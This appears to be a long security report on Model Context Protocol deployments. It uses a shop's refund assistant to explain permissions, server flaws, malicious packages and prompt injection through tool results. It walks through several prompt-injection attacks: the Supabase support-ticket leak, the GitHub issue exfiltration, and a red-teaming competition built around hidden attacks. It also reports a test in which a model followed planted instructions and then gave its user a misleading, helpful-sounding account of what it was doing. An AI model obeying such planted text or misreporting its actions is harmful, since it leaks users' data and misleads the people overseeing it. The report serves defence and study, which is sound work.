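The simplest way to limit the damage is to give the assistant fewer permissions. The shop could issue tokens with `orders:read` by default and reserve `refunds:write` for staff who handle refunds. Hostile text in a ticket then can't produce a refund through a trainee's account, even if it misleads the model.

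The official guidance recommends starting with low-risk scopes and requesting others only when the client first needs them. It also lists common mistakes, such as using scopes that cover everything and bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts. A client that avoids these mistakes can still end up with broad permissions. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client should request every scope the server lists, since a general-purpose client can't know which ones it needs. As an example of overly broad access, the NSA cites GitHub's MCP server, which could get blanket access to a user's private and public repositories.

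Step-up authorisation gives less control over individual refunds than it seems to. When the assistant first tries to issue one, the employee sees a consent page for the scope `refunds:write`. The page needn't mention order 88310, and it can't show why the model attempted the refund. An employee who issues refunds every day would probably approve one even if a hostile ticket caused the attempt. The client should then request its old scopes along with the new one to keep its existing permissions. Later tokens therefore permit refunds too, so the consent the employee gave while handling ticket 4127 also covers ticket 4128.

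Scopes can be somewhat more precise than this, because a server may require different scopes depending on a call's arguments. The order server could, for example, require a separate scope for refunds above €100. That would limit how much an attacker could get from a single refund, but it wouldn't help the server distinguish a justified €39 refund from an unjustified one.

### Authorising each call

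Tigera compares a broad scope to a key to a building, which doesn't determine what its holder may do inside. The official guidance similarly lists relying on a token's scopes without further authorisation logic on the server as a common mistake.

The order server can add that logic by checking the order itself and refusing the refund if delivery was more than thirty days ago or the customer has already been refunded. This stops the refund of the fifty-day-old kettle whether the employee, the model or the ticket caused it. But if the kettle arrived last week, the server can't tell whether the lid is cracked or why the model proposed the refund.

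Many servers don't check who is calling. Huang, Dai and colleagues analysed 6,137 servers with a tool that traces whether the code checks authorisation before a sensitive operation, then tested some of the servers while they were running. They found missing, cached or reused authorisation in 2,846 (46.4%). Typically, a user logs in once, the server keeps the resulting credentials, and any other program that can reach the server may then use them. The share was higher, 52%, among servers for software developers, which often offer powerful tools. A missing check matters less on a local server that only one client can reach, so the 46.4% isn't a direct measure of how many servers a stranger could attack.

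Binding authorisation to the caller fixes this flaw. It would make no difference to the refund, because the employee's assistant is the right caller.

### Exchanged tokens and managed consent

Token passthrough is banned, but if the order server uses only its own credentials at the payment company, the payment company can't tell which employee a refund is for. A separate OAuth standard, token exchange, addresses this. The order server presents the token it received to an authorisation server and gets a new one with the payment company as its audience. The new token can have fewer permissions and expire sooner, which makes it less useful if stolen. It can also record that the order server is acting for employee 17, which makes the payment company's logs more useful.

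In a token exchange, the authorisation server relies on the token it receives, which is just as valid when a ticket has misled the model. The exchange preserves information about who authorised whom, but it can't add information about the ticket because the first token contained none. Chains in which agents call other agents are harder still. Zhou and colleagues cite the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, which regards repeated delegation and the narrowing of permissions at each step as unsolved.

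Companies can also shift authorisation from individual employees to the organisation. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes one way to do this, Cross App Access, and the Model Context Protocol now lists Enterprise Managed Authorization among its official extensions. An administrator can then decide which servers all staff may use, and employees see fewer consent pages that they would approve out of habit. The administrator knows more about the servers than a support employee does, but decides long before any particular ticket arrives.

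### An identity for each agent

In MCP's use of OAuth, the client belongs to the host, and the agent that chose the call has no identity of its own. In Tigera's example, two hundred agents behind one host share a single client identity. After a bad refund, the order server's log would show which host sent the request but not which agent. Tigera has an interest in the argument because it sells a product that gives agents separate identities, but its description of the gap matches the specification. Researchers have proposed extending OAuth with credentials for individual agents, so that a server could see and log the whole chain of delegation.

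With separate identities, the shop could let one agent read tickets but not issue refunds, and another issue refunds but not read tickets. A hostile ticket could then mislead only the agent that can't issue refunds. The second agent still has to learn which order to refund, though. If the first agent passes on a free-text summary, the summary may still contain the customer's instructions. If it passes on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, the customer has much less influence over the second agent, but the first agent can still choose the wrong reason.

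The order server can't detect this, because an agent keeps the same identity after a ticket has misled it. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, version 2026-07-28 documents a common way to attach tracing identifiers to requests, which makes it easier to match the order server's log with the host's record of the conversation. With such an identifier in both logs, the shop could trace a suspicious refund back to ticket 4127, though usually only after the customer has been paid.

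## Execution: what the server does with arguments a model wrote

After the order server accepts the token, it runs code on the arguments in the request. A model wrote those arguments, possibly after reading a hostile ticket, so they can be dangerous even if the employee is honest and the client is genuine. The security company Cyata points out in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure* that anyone who can influence the model's context can trigger tool calls with arguments they control.

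Ordinary software flaws matter more in an MCP server than in a program that only staff use, because a customer's ticket might lead the model to send the order server a malformed order number. Attackers can also bypass the model, because an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client, as PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains. The MCP tools page for version 2026-07-28 requires servers to validate all tool inputs, which helps in both cases.

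*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 81% of the vulnerabilities, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation, such as a shell command or a database query, without proper checks. This is a share of known flaws, so it does not measure how common vulnerable servers are. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source server projects. That study analysed the code without running it, which can miss flaws and raise false alarms.

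Tools that run terminal commands are fairly rare, making up 5% of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined. Another 28% access the web, files or databases, and these appear in many kinds of servers.

### What a schema can check

The argument schema for the refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{5}$" },
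    "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 500 }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A server that enforces this schema rejects an order number containing a file path, a refund of €5,000, and any argument that isn't listed. It still accepts order 88301 when the customer complained about order 88310, because both numbers have five digits. The client also receives the schema, but the server can't rely on it to check the arguments, because a malicious client would skip the check.

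Some arguments can't have such a narrow form. The text of an email may contain almost anything, and a well-formed web address may lead to a machine inside the shop's network. The NSA therefore recommends checking arguments against both a schema and the setting in which the program will use them. Its example is an AI calculator with a "context" argument, which an attacker might use to make the program read or write files even though the calculation and its result look valid.

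Shi and colleagues propose putting security guidance into tool descriptions and having the model review its calls before they run. Only 7% of the tools they examined had such guidance. With their system, 0.13% of attack attempts succeeded in a test based on 792 malicious prompts. They argue that this takes less effort than repairing each server's code. But the defense works only if a model composes the call. Anyone who can reach the server directly can write their own requests, ignore the description, and exploit the unrepaired code.

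### Commands and file paths

Command injection happens when a program builds a command from text it receives and part of that text changes what the command does. Anthropic's Git server had this kind of flaw. Git could interpret a value as one of its options and overwrite files, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025). The repaired server rejects values that look like options. It also checks that the value refers to something in the repository, which a schema couldn't do.

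The same server had a path traversal flaw, which let a file path in an argument lead it outside its permitted folder. An operator could restrict the server to one repository, but the server didn't check the paths in later calls against that limit. According to The Hacker News' *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server* (2026), an attacker could exploit the flaws to reach any repository on the machine. The article lists the command flaw's severity as 8.1 out of 10 (high) under the older scoring system and 6.4 (medium) under the newer one.

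Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* reports that an attacker could exploit the Git server's flaws in any configuration. If the user had also connected a server for local files, an attacker could combine the two servers to run code. A review of each server on its own could easily miss this combination.

Both kinds of flaw also occur in servers other than Anthropic's. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which Padilla says analysed 39,884 code repositories, lists command injection, path traversal and request forgery in many small open-source servers.

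### Web addresses chosen by the model

Some tools fetch a web address that the model supplies, which can expose the server to server-side request forgery. A hostile address in the tool's arguments can make the server send a request to an internal database. A malicious server can attempt the same kind of attack on a client during OAuth discovery.

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations fixed this type of flaw after an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, notified them. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not restrict redirects or check which machine an address led to. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, along with protection against DNS rebinding.

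JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had copied the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it adapted the code. The other three organisations were the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin said in October that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings.

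In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no shared code would make this mistake independently, and he regards the five repairs as confirmation. The repairs do make coincidence or copied code unlikely explanations. But he found all five cases himself while looking for this flaw, and the number of servers without it is unknown, so the cases can't show how common it is.

The flaw is also easy to repair badly. Shi and colleagues describe a server called Markdownify, which converts web pages to text and at first checked only that the address wasn't empty. A later patch blocked private network addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still bypass it. Detecting the flaw from outside can also involve guesswork. In one of Padilla's cases, the main evidence was that a server took 11.9 seconds to respond to a request for an internal cloud address, compared with 0.3 seconds normally.

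### Missing authentication and mixed-up users

Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, can offer its workflows to other applications as MCP tools. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) describes two critical flaws that attackers can exploit without an account. The first lets them bypass authentication, and the second lets them run code. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, says the second can be exploited through the listing of MCP tools.

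Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default, signed visitors in with full administrator rights. A note in the code warned that it was only for development. Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, fixes both flaws and turns automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8, released the same day, still has the flaws, so administrators who updated to the newest 1.12 release remained exposed. IBM offers no workaround. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists two earlier flaws that let attackers run commands; version 1.11.0 fixed them.

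A server can require authentication and still fail to check what each caller may do. PortSwigger warns that hiding a tool from some users may not stop them from calling it. If the order server leaves the refund tool off a trainee's list, it must also refuse a refund call from the trainee. IBM describes a more serious failure in Langflow, CVE-2026-7663. In projects set up to use OAuth, one MCP endpoint didn't enforce authorisation properly, so a stranger could reach other users' files and run tools with administrator rights.

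Servers can also mix up users who have logged in correctly, as in the Asana case that the Coalition for Secure AI cites. IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to information disclosure* describes a flaw in Langflow with a similar effect. Langflow stored discovered tools in a cache shared by several users and labelled them only by server name. If two users had each connected a server called "orders", the second user's workflow could use the first user's connection and return the first user's data, without either user doing anything wrong.

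### A tool for testing servers

MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, accepted unverified inputs, and an attacker could send it messages that made it run code, according to the NSA. Developers may take less care with a test tool than with a live service, but it runs on machines that often hold source code and passwords for live systems. A shop that never uses Inspector could still be harmed if an attacker used it to break into the help-desk company.

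The table lists one documented case for each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Case | Affected versions | Repair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Anthropic's Git server, CVE-2025-68144 | Before 2025.12.18 | 2025.12.18 | GitLab |
| Path traversal | Anthropic's Git server, CVE-2025-68145 | Before 2025.12.18 | 2025.12.18 | The Hacker News |
| Request forgery | Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, CVE-2026-14540 | 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 | Address checks | Stanciuc |
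| Missing authentication | Langflow, CVE-2026-93680 | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 1.13.0 | The Hacker News |
| Weak separation of tenants | Asana's MCP server, 2025 | Hosted service | Up to the operator | Coalition for Secure AI |
| Flaw in a development tool | MCP Inspector, CVE-2025-49596 | Before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 | NSA |

A published fix helps only if someone installs it. Shi and colleagues found that maintainers generally respond slowly to vulnerability reports. Padilla found that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared about three days later. Padilla attributes this to hasty deployment without security review, although servers set up for a quick test would disappear too.

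### Installing a local server means running its code

A local server inherits the user's rights and, as Padilla notes, the environment variables of the program that started it, which may contain credentials for other services. A malicious local server can therefore read the employee's files as soon as it starts, without misleading the model or waiting for a tool call, and no approval prompt or narrow OAuth scope will stop it.

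The Model Context Protocol security guidance describes three ways a local server can lead to an attack. The configuration that starts the server may contain a hostile command, the server may contain malicious code, or a website may use DNS rebinding to reach a harmless but poorly protected server. To prevent DNS rebinding attacks, servers that use HTTP must check the `Origin` header, where a browser states which site a request comes from. Local servers should also accept connections only from their own machine.

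If a host offers one-click installation, it must show the user the exact start command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and ask for approval. This helps against a command that openly deletes files, but much less against malicious code inside the server, because a malicious package's start command looks just like that of a harmless one. Limiting what the server can access, for example with a sandbox, offers better protection.

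### Malicious packages

Developers usually distribute local servers as packages through public registries such as npm. The best-documented malicious MCP package is `postmark-mcp`, which the security company Koi reported in September 2025. It let AI assistants send email through the Postmark email service, but Postmark hadn't published it. The first fifteen versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the package's developer controlled.

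If the shop had used this package, the developer would have received copies of its order confirmations and replies to complaints. The model would have called the right tool with the right arguments, and the emails would have reached the right customers. A comparison of tool definitions would have missed the change, which was in the code. The developer later removed the package from npm, but that didn't remove it from machines where people had already installed it.

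*Why MCP security is different* points out that a local server, unlike a remote one, changes only when someone installs an update. The user therefore has a chance to inspect the new version, unless the start command always fetches the latest release. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, recommends specifying an exact version. A shop that did so would have avoided version 1.0.16 until someone chose to install it, but it would also have kept the flawed Git server until someone noticed the repair. Specifying exact versions therefore requires someone to follow security notices.

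The NSA reports that some MCP systems automatically searched public package registries for a tool's name. An attacker could publish code under that name, and the system might load it instead of the intended tool.

### New duties for server authors

Version 2026-07-28 of MCP removed sessions, so server developers now have to do some of the work that sessions did, such as checking state handles. They also have more work to do when a request needs an answer from the user.

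When the order server asks the employee to confirm a refund, the `requestState` string it sends through the client might contain the amount, which a malicious client could change. The Model Context Protocol page on multi round-trip requests therefore requires the server to protect the string whenever it influences authorisation, access to data or business logic. Servers commonly add a checksum computed with a secret key so that they can detect changes.

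The protected string should also identify the user and the original request, and expire soon. Even so, a client could send the same valid string twice before it expires. A server that must pay a refund only once has to keep its own record of which refunds it has paid.

The official Python SDK does part of this work by sealing each outgoing string and verifying it on return, according to Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documentation. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the specification leaves developers to choose an encoding, a key management method, a size limit and a policy on repeated use. Developers can also keep the details on the server and send only a reference to them.

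Servers must also reject a call if the method or tool name in its HTTP headers doesn't match the message body. Suppose the shop's gateway blocks refunds at night by reading the tool name in the header. If the header named the lookup tool and the body named the refund tool, the gateway would let the request through, and a server that read only the body would pay the refund. The rule exists for this reason, according to the Model Context Protocol page on Streamable HTTP. Servers built for older versions of the protocol may not compare the headers with the body, so the page advises gateways that enforce rules based on these headers to reject requests in versions that don't require the comparison.

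A server can also mark arguments for the client to copy into headers, for example so that a gateway can route requests by region. Any gateway along the way can read these headers, so developers should not mark passwords, access tokens or personal data. This is only a recommendation, and if a developer ignores it, a client that follows the specification will copy the secret anyway. Clients convert some values to Base64, but anyone can reverse that encoding.

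The specification doesn't allow copying arguments of type `number`, so the shop's gateway couldn't use this feature to limit the `amount` in the schema above unless the developers expressed refunds as a whole number of cents.

### Forecasts and observed attacks

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai predicted before the July release how attackers might exploit careless implementations of the specification. They expect attackers to guess identifiers and take over other users' workflows, or to claim administrator status in the unsigned metadata that accompanies each request. Attackers might also start resource-intensive background tasks and disconnect, leaving the server to do the work. MCP requires hosts to isolate the interactive panels that servers can show inside them, but they also warn that a malicious script in a panel could still display a false prompt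 or steal the data visible there.

These forecasts are plausible because each resembles a familiar flaw in web applications. However, they are based on the release candidate and come from Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) repeats them but relies on Akamai's analysis, so it isn't independent evidence.

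The observed incidents are simpler. Besides Asana's leak and the Postmark package, they include attacks on Langflow. In September, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768, which lets someone without an account run Python code. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported exploitation attempts in October. Trent adds that criminals used an older flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in ransomware campaigns. An attacker could exploit these flaws without misleading a language model, so the attacks are stronger evidence about the dangers of exposed AI software than about MCP itself.

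The two critical Langflow flaws from October 2026 involve MCP. As of 30 October, neither was in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, although six other Langflow flaws were. Trent found no publicly confirmed attacks as of early November. However, a public security-testing toolkit already includes a module that uses the authentication bypass to list a server's tools, which makes exposed servers easier to find.

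## The response: returned data that the model may follow as instructions

After the ticket server reads ticket 4127, it returns the customer's complaint, and the host adds it to the model's context. The complaint can contain instructions aimed at the model even if the help-desk company runs its server honestly and competently, because the server's job is to pass on what customers write. An attacker needs control of a server to poison a tool definition, but can poison a result through a form, an inbox or a web page that outsiders can write to.

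### What a result can contain

In version 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol, a tool result can contain text, images, audio, links to resources, embedded resources and structured JSON data. Any of these can contain an outsider's words. If the customer attaches a photo of the kettle, the model may read writing in the photo that a text-only filter would miss.

Since version 2025-06-18, the Model Context Protocol has allowed tool results to include links to resources, which the client may fetch after the result arrives. A linked resource doesn't have to appear in the server's own list of resources, so an administrator who reviewed that list before approving the server may never have seen the resource.

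Error messages also reach the model, and following them often helps it correct a failed call. This makes them a convenient way for an attacker to disguise instructions. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tool results disguised as error messages succeeded about twice as often as instructions in data that a benign tool fetched.

Servers can annotate content with its intended audience, its priority and the time of its last change, but these annotations have no field for the author. The host can identify the ticket server as the source of the text, but unless the host's developers wrote special code for this server, it can't determine that the help-desk company's software set the ticket's status and a customer wrote the message.

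The specification requires servers to "sanitize" tool outputs and recommends that clients validate results before the model reads them. Web developers can sanitize text for a browser by neutralizing the characters it would treat as code. Language models have no such characters, and an ordinary sentence can work as an instruction.

### What an output schema can check

A server can publish an output schema for a tool, which describes the structured data that the tool returns. The schema for reading a ticket might look like this:

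```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "ticket_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$" },
    "status": { "enum": ["open", "waiting", "closed"] },
    "message": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 2000 }
  },
  "required": ["ticket_id", "status", "message"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If a server publishes a schema, its structured results must match it, and clients should check that they do. Here `status` can only be one of three words, so it can't contain a hidden instruction. But `message` accepts any text of up to 2,000 characters. A complaint about a cracked lid passes the check, and so does an instruction to refund an order that the rules exclude. The shop can't drop the field, because the assistant needs the complaint. It can only restrict the other fields so that fewer of them can carry hostile text.

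Many results don't get even this check. Output schemas are optional, and since July 2026 the structured data can be any JSON value, including a single string, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. The MCP server of Supabase, a database company, sends no structured data at all. Servers that send structured data should also repeat it as plain text for older clients. If a client checks the structured version but gives the model the text version, the model reads unchecked text.

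### The Supabase support ticket

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how to extract private data from a Supabase database through a support ticket. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Simon Willison, 2025) describes the demonstration.

An attacker submits a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI coding agent. When a developer later asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets, it fetches them from the database through Supabase's MCP server, including the attacker's. The agent follows the instructions in that ticket by reading a private table of integration tokens and adding the contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

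The attacker's account had no right to see that table. Supabase databases can enforce such limits with row-level security, a set of rules for which rows each user may read. The agent, however, connected with a role that is exempt from these rules by design, so its query could read everything. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) argues that row-level security stays fully enforced under MCP, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case.

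When Supabase replied in September 2025, it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. By then its developers had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to mislead. They had also experimented with using language models to look for dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and that developers should never connect an AI agent directly to production data.

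Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which its documentation already recommended when Willison wrote about the case in July 2025. In that mode the demonstrated attack fails at the last step, because the agent can't add a message to the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, since the agent can read private data and reveal it in some other way.

In July 2026 these protections still depended on the developer. Supabase recommends read-only mode and limiting the server to one project, and the addresses its dashboard generates include both settings. But the basic address in its setup instructions includes neither, and without the project limit the server can reach every project in the account.

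### The GitHub issue

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described a similar attack through GitHub's official MCP server about six weeks before Willison's post. Developers store and discuss code in GitHub repositories, and anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public one.

The researchers created a demonstration user with one public repository and several private ones, and placed a hostile issue in the public one. The user asked the agent, Claude 4 Opus running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

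The agent used the user's own access to GitHub, and the user could legitimately have made every call. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many choose "always allow" and stop watching. The company doesn't report how often the attack worked.

Invariant Labs argued that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub alone couldn't solve the problem by changing it. It recommended a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the agent from moving from public to private data, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories. Invariant Labs had a product for enforcing the rule.

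A server can prevent some data leaks. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began to block tool calls that involve public repositories and contain an exposed secret, such as an access token, although most users can override the block. GitHub acknowledges that this doesn't stop leaks of other data, which would include a salary.

In December, GitHub (2025) announced two further measures. The server now removes invisible characters, hidden HTML and hidden text in code blocks from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. This filtering is on by default. It makes it harder to hide instructions from people who read the same page, but visible instructions still reach the model. The second measure, lockdown mode, is optional. In public repositories, it withholds from the model any content written by people without push access (the right to change the repository's code).

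Lockdown mode would probably have stopped the demonstrated attack, because an outsider wrote the issue. Invariant Labs therefore underestimated what a server can do when it can identify the author of each text. But some agents are meant to read what outsiders write. GitHub says developers may need to turn lockdown mode off for tasks such as sorting issues and detecting spam, and the shop's assistant likewise has to read customers' tickets. The filter can also have bugs. Aikido, which tracks software vulnerabilities, reports that GitHub's server could misjudge who had push access until version 1.0.3.

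### Three servers that are harmless alone

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the pattern behind both cases. It warns that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Supabase's and GitHub's servers each provided all three.

In the shop, the three abilities come from three companies' servers. The ticket server delivers untrusted text but can't access the order database. The order server holds private data but can't send it to anyone outside. The email server can send messages but holds no private data. Someone who reviewed each server separately could reasonably approve all of them. Once the host connects them to the same model, a ticket can lead the model to look up other customers' addresses and email them to the attacker. Willison criticizes MCP for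 encouraging people to mix tools from different sources in this way, and says the individual vendors can't protect users who do.

A route for leaking data is easy to overlook because it can be a tool that isn't meant for sending data. In the two cases, the data left through a support ticket and a pull request. Willison adds that the web address of an image request, or of a link the user clicks, can also carry stolen data.

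Willison's rule is to avoid the combination. In a later post, he argues that removing one of the three parts is the only reliable defence against this kind of theft, and that the means of sending data out is usually the easiest to remove. This is hard for the shop, because an assistant that could write only to customers could still send data to the person who wrote the hostile ticket, who is a customer.

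The rule also covers only theft of data. A customer who gets an undeserved refund through a hostile ticket doesn't need to learn anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to such cases. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
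- it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" means altering something, for example by paying a refund. An agent that needs all three must not work without a person's approval or another reliable check. The shop's assistant has all three, so it needs such a check.

Meta also allows an agent to switch between permitted pairs during a session. The agent could first browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This doesn't suit the shop, because the assistant has to read both the ticket and the order before it issues the refund and sends the email.

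Meta acknowledges the rule's limits. It doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or lesser results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. It doesn't suit background tasks well because nobody is there to approve anything, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed that this last limit is serious.

Neither rule accounts for how likely a particular model is to follow hostile text. Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three abilities, which is no longer true of the most resistant models. But he also argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. The weight this argument deserves depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. A shop might accept a small risk of losing €39, but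 probably not the same risk of publishing its customer list.

### A competition in hidden attacks

Dziemian and colleagues report the largest public test of such attacks, a competition that the security company Gray Swan organised with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

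The agent used tools in 18 of the scenarios, for tasks such as online shopping or finance. Another 15 involved programming, and in eight the agent operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario began with a harmless request and a partly completed conversation. Participants could write only one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a file, and had to use it to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action.

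Attackers also had to keep the attack hidden. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a hostile marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final reply, partly on whether it revealed the attack. This second check applied in 34 scenarios, and in the other seven the harmful action alone counted as success.

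The organisers added this requirement because users tend to read only the final reply, and the record of tool calls, though often available, is long and hard to check. The requirement also means that the headline success rates understate how often agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on the reply, so its success rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%. It took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, and only about a quarter of those passed the check on the reply.

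Scenarios with tools, which are the closest to MCP, had the highest success rate at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for programming. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. An attacker who finds a way past the strongest model may therefore be able to use it almost anywhere. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American institute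 CAISI, draws the same conclusion. It adds that competitions are useful because people adapt their attacks, whereas a fixed test becomes outdated.

The organisers describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that may make them more resistant. A real attacker might have several turns and adapt to the agent's replies, which the competition didn't test.

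Dziemian (2026) warns in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that a 0.5% attack success rate is a serious risk for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day. That overstates the problem a little, because most of those inputs aren't attacks. But an attacker who submits 200 tickets as effective as the competition's entries should expect about one success, and tickets take little effort to write.

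### Rates for newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the competition. The published results for newer models come from different tests, and many of those tests don't count single attempts.

OpenAI's own tests are among the closest to measuring how often a single attempt succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded on average in 2.94% to 3.77% of cases, while direct attacks on the Sol model through the chat succeeded in about 0.05%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports an October result from OpenAI, which implies that about 2.9% of indirect attacks on that newer model succeeded.

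The Decoder reports that the attack success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark gives the attacker up to 15 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt should be lower. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to that date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

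The security company PromptArmor reports higher rates in *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and attacks based on ones the company has found in real products. These rates are shares of test cases, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Model | Success rate | What the rate counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | OpenAI's indirect attacks | TechRepublic |
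| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Cross |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Success within 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | Success within 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | Test cases on office tasks | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | Test cases on office tasks | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | Test cases on office tasks | PromptArmor |
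| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | Test cases on office tasks | PromptArmor |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | Test cases on office tasks | PromptArmor |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with rates that differ by a factor of nearly nine. In the Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned, it had yet another rate, 19.03%, which was far above the rates for Anthropic's own models. The choice of attacks and tasks evidently affects the rate as much as the choice of model does, and each developer's models look good in the tests that it ran or paid for. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in reporting high rates.

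Low attack success rates on familiar tests are also weaker evidence than they used to be. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is why it trained a model to invent new attacks. The newest models from the leading developers resist most published attacks, but an attacker with new ideas may succeed considerably more often than the lowest figures suggest.

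In a test by the security company Reco, Claude Fable 5 followed instructions hidden in a note in a customer's record while doing work similar to the shop's. It was helping a user write a follow-up message to the customer, and the hidden instructions were to look up an unrelated company's deals. The model had been told to treat such notes as data and never follow them, but it made the query anyway and told the user that it was checking for an existing deal, which sounded helpful.

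### After the first result

A hostile result can take effect many calls later because its text stays in the context. The text of ticket 4127 is still there when the employee moves on to ticket 4128. If the employee later asks for a list of the day's refunds, the model may combine that request with instructions it read in ticket 4127 hours earlier. Meta's rule therefore applies to everything an agent can do in a session, and a new session must begin with a fresh context.

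A fresh context doesn't help if the assistant saves notes for later sessions. A model that has followed a hostile ticket may record a false rule about refunds, and in the next session the rule looks like the assistant's own knowledge instead of a customer's text. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's rule, argues that "change state" will need to include an agent's own notes as more agents keep them. If it does, an agent that reads outsiders' text and saves notes has two of the three properties even without a tool for sending or paying.

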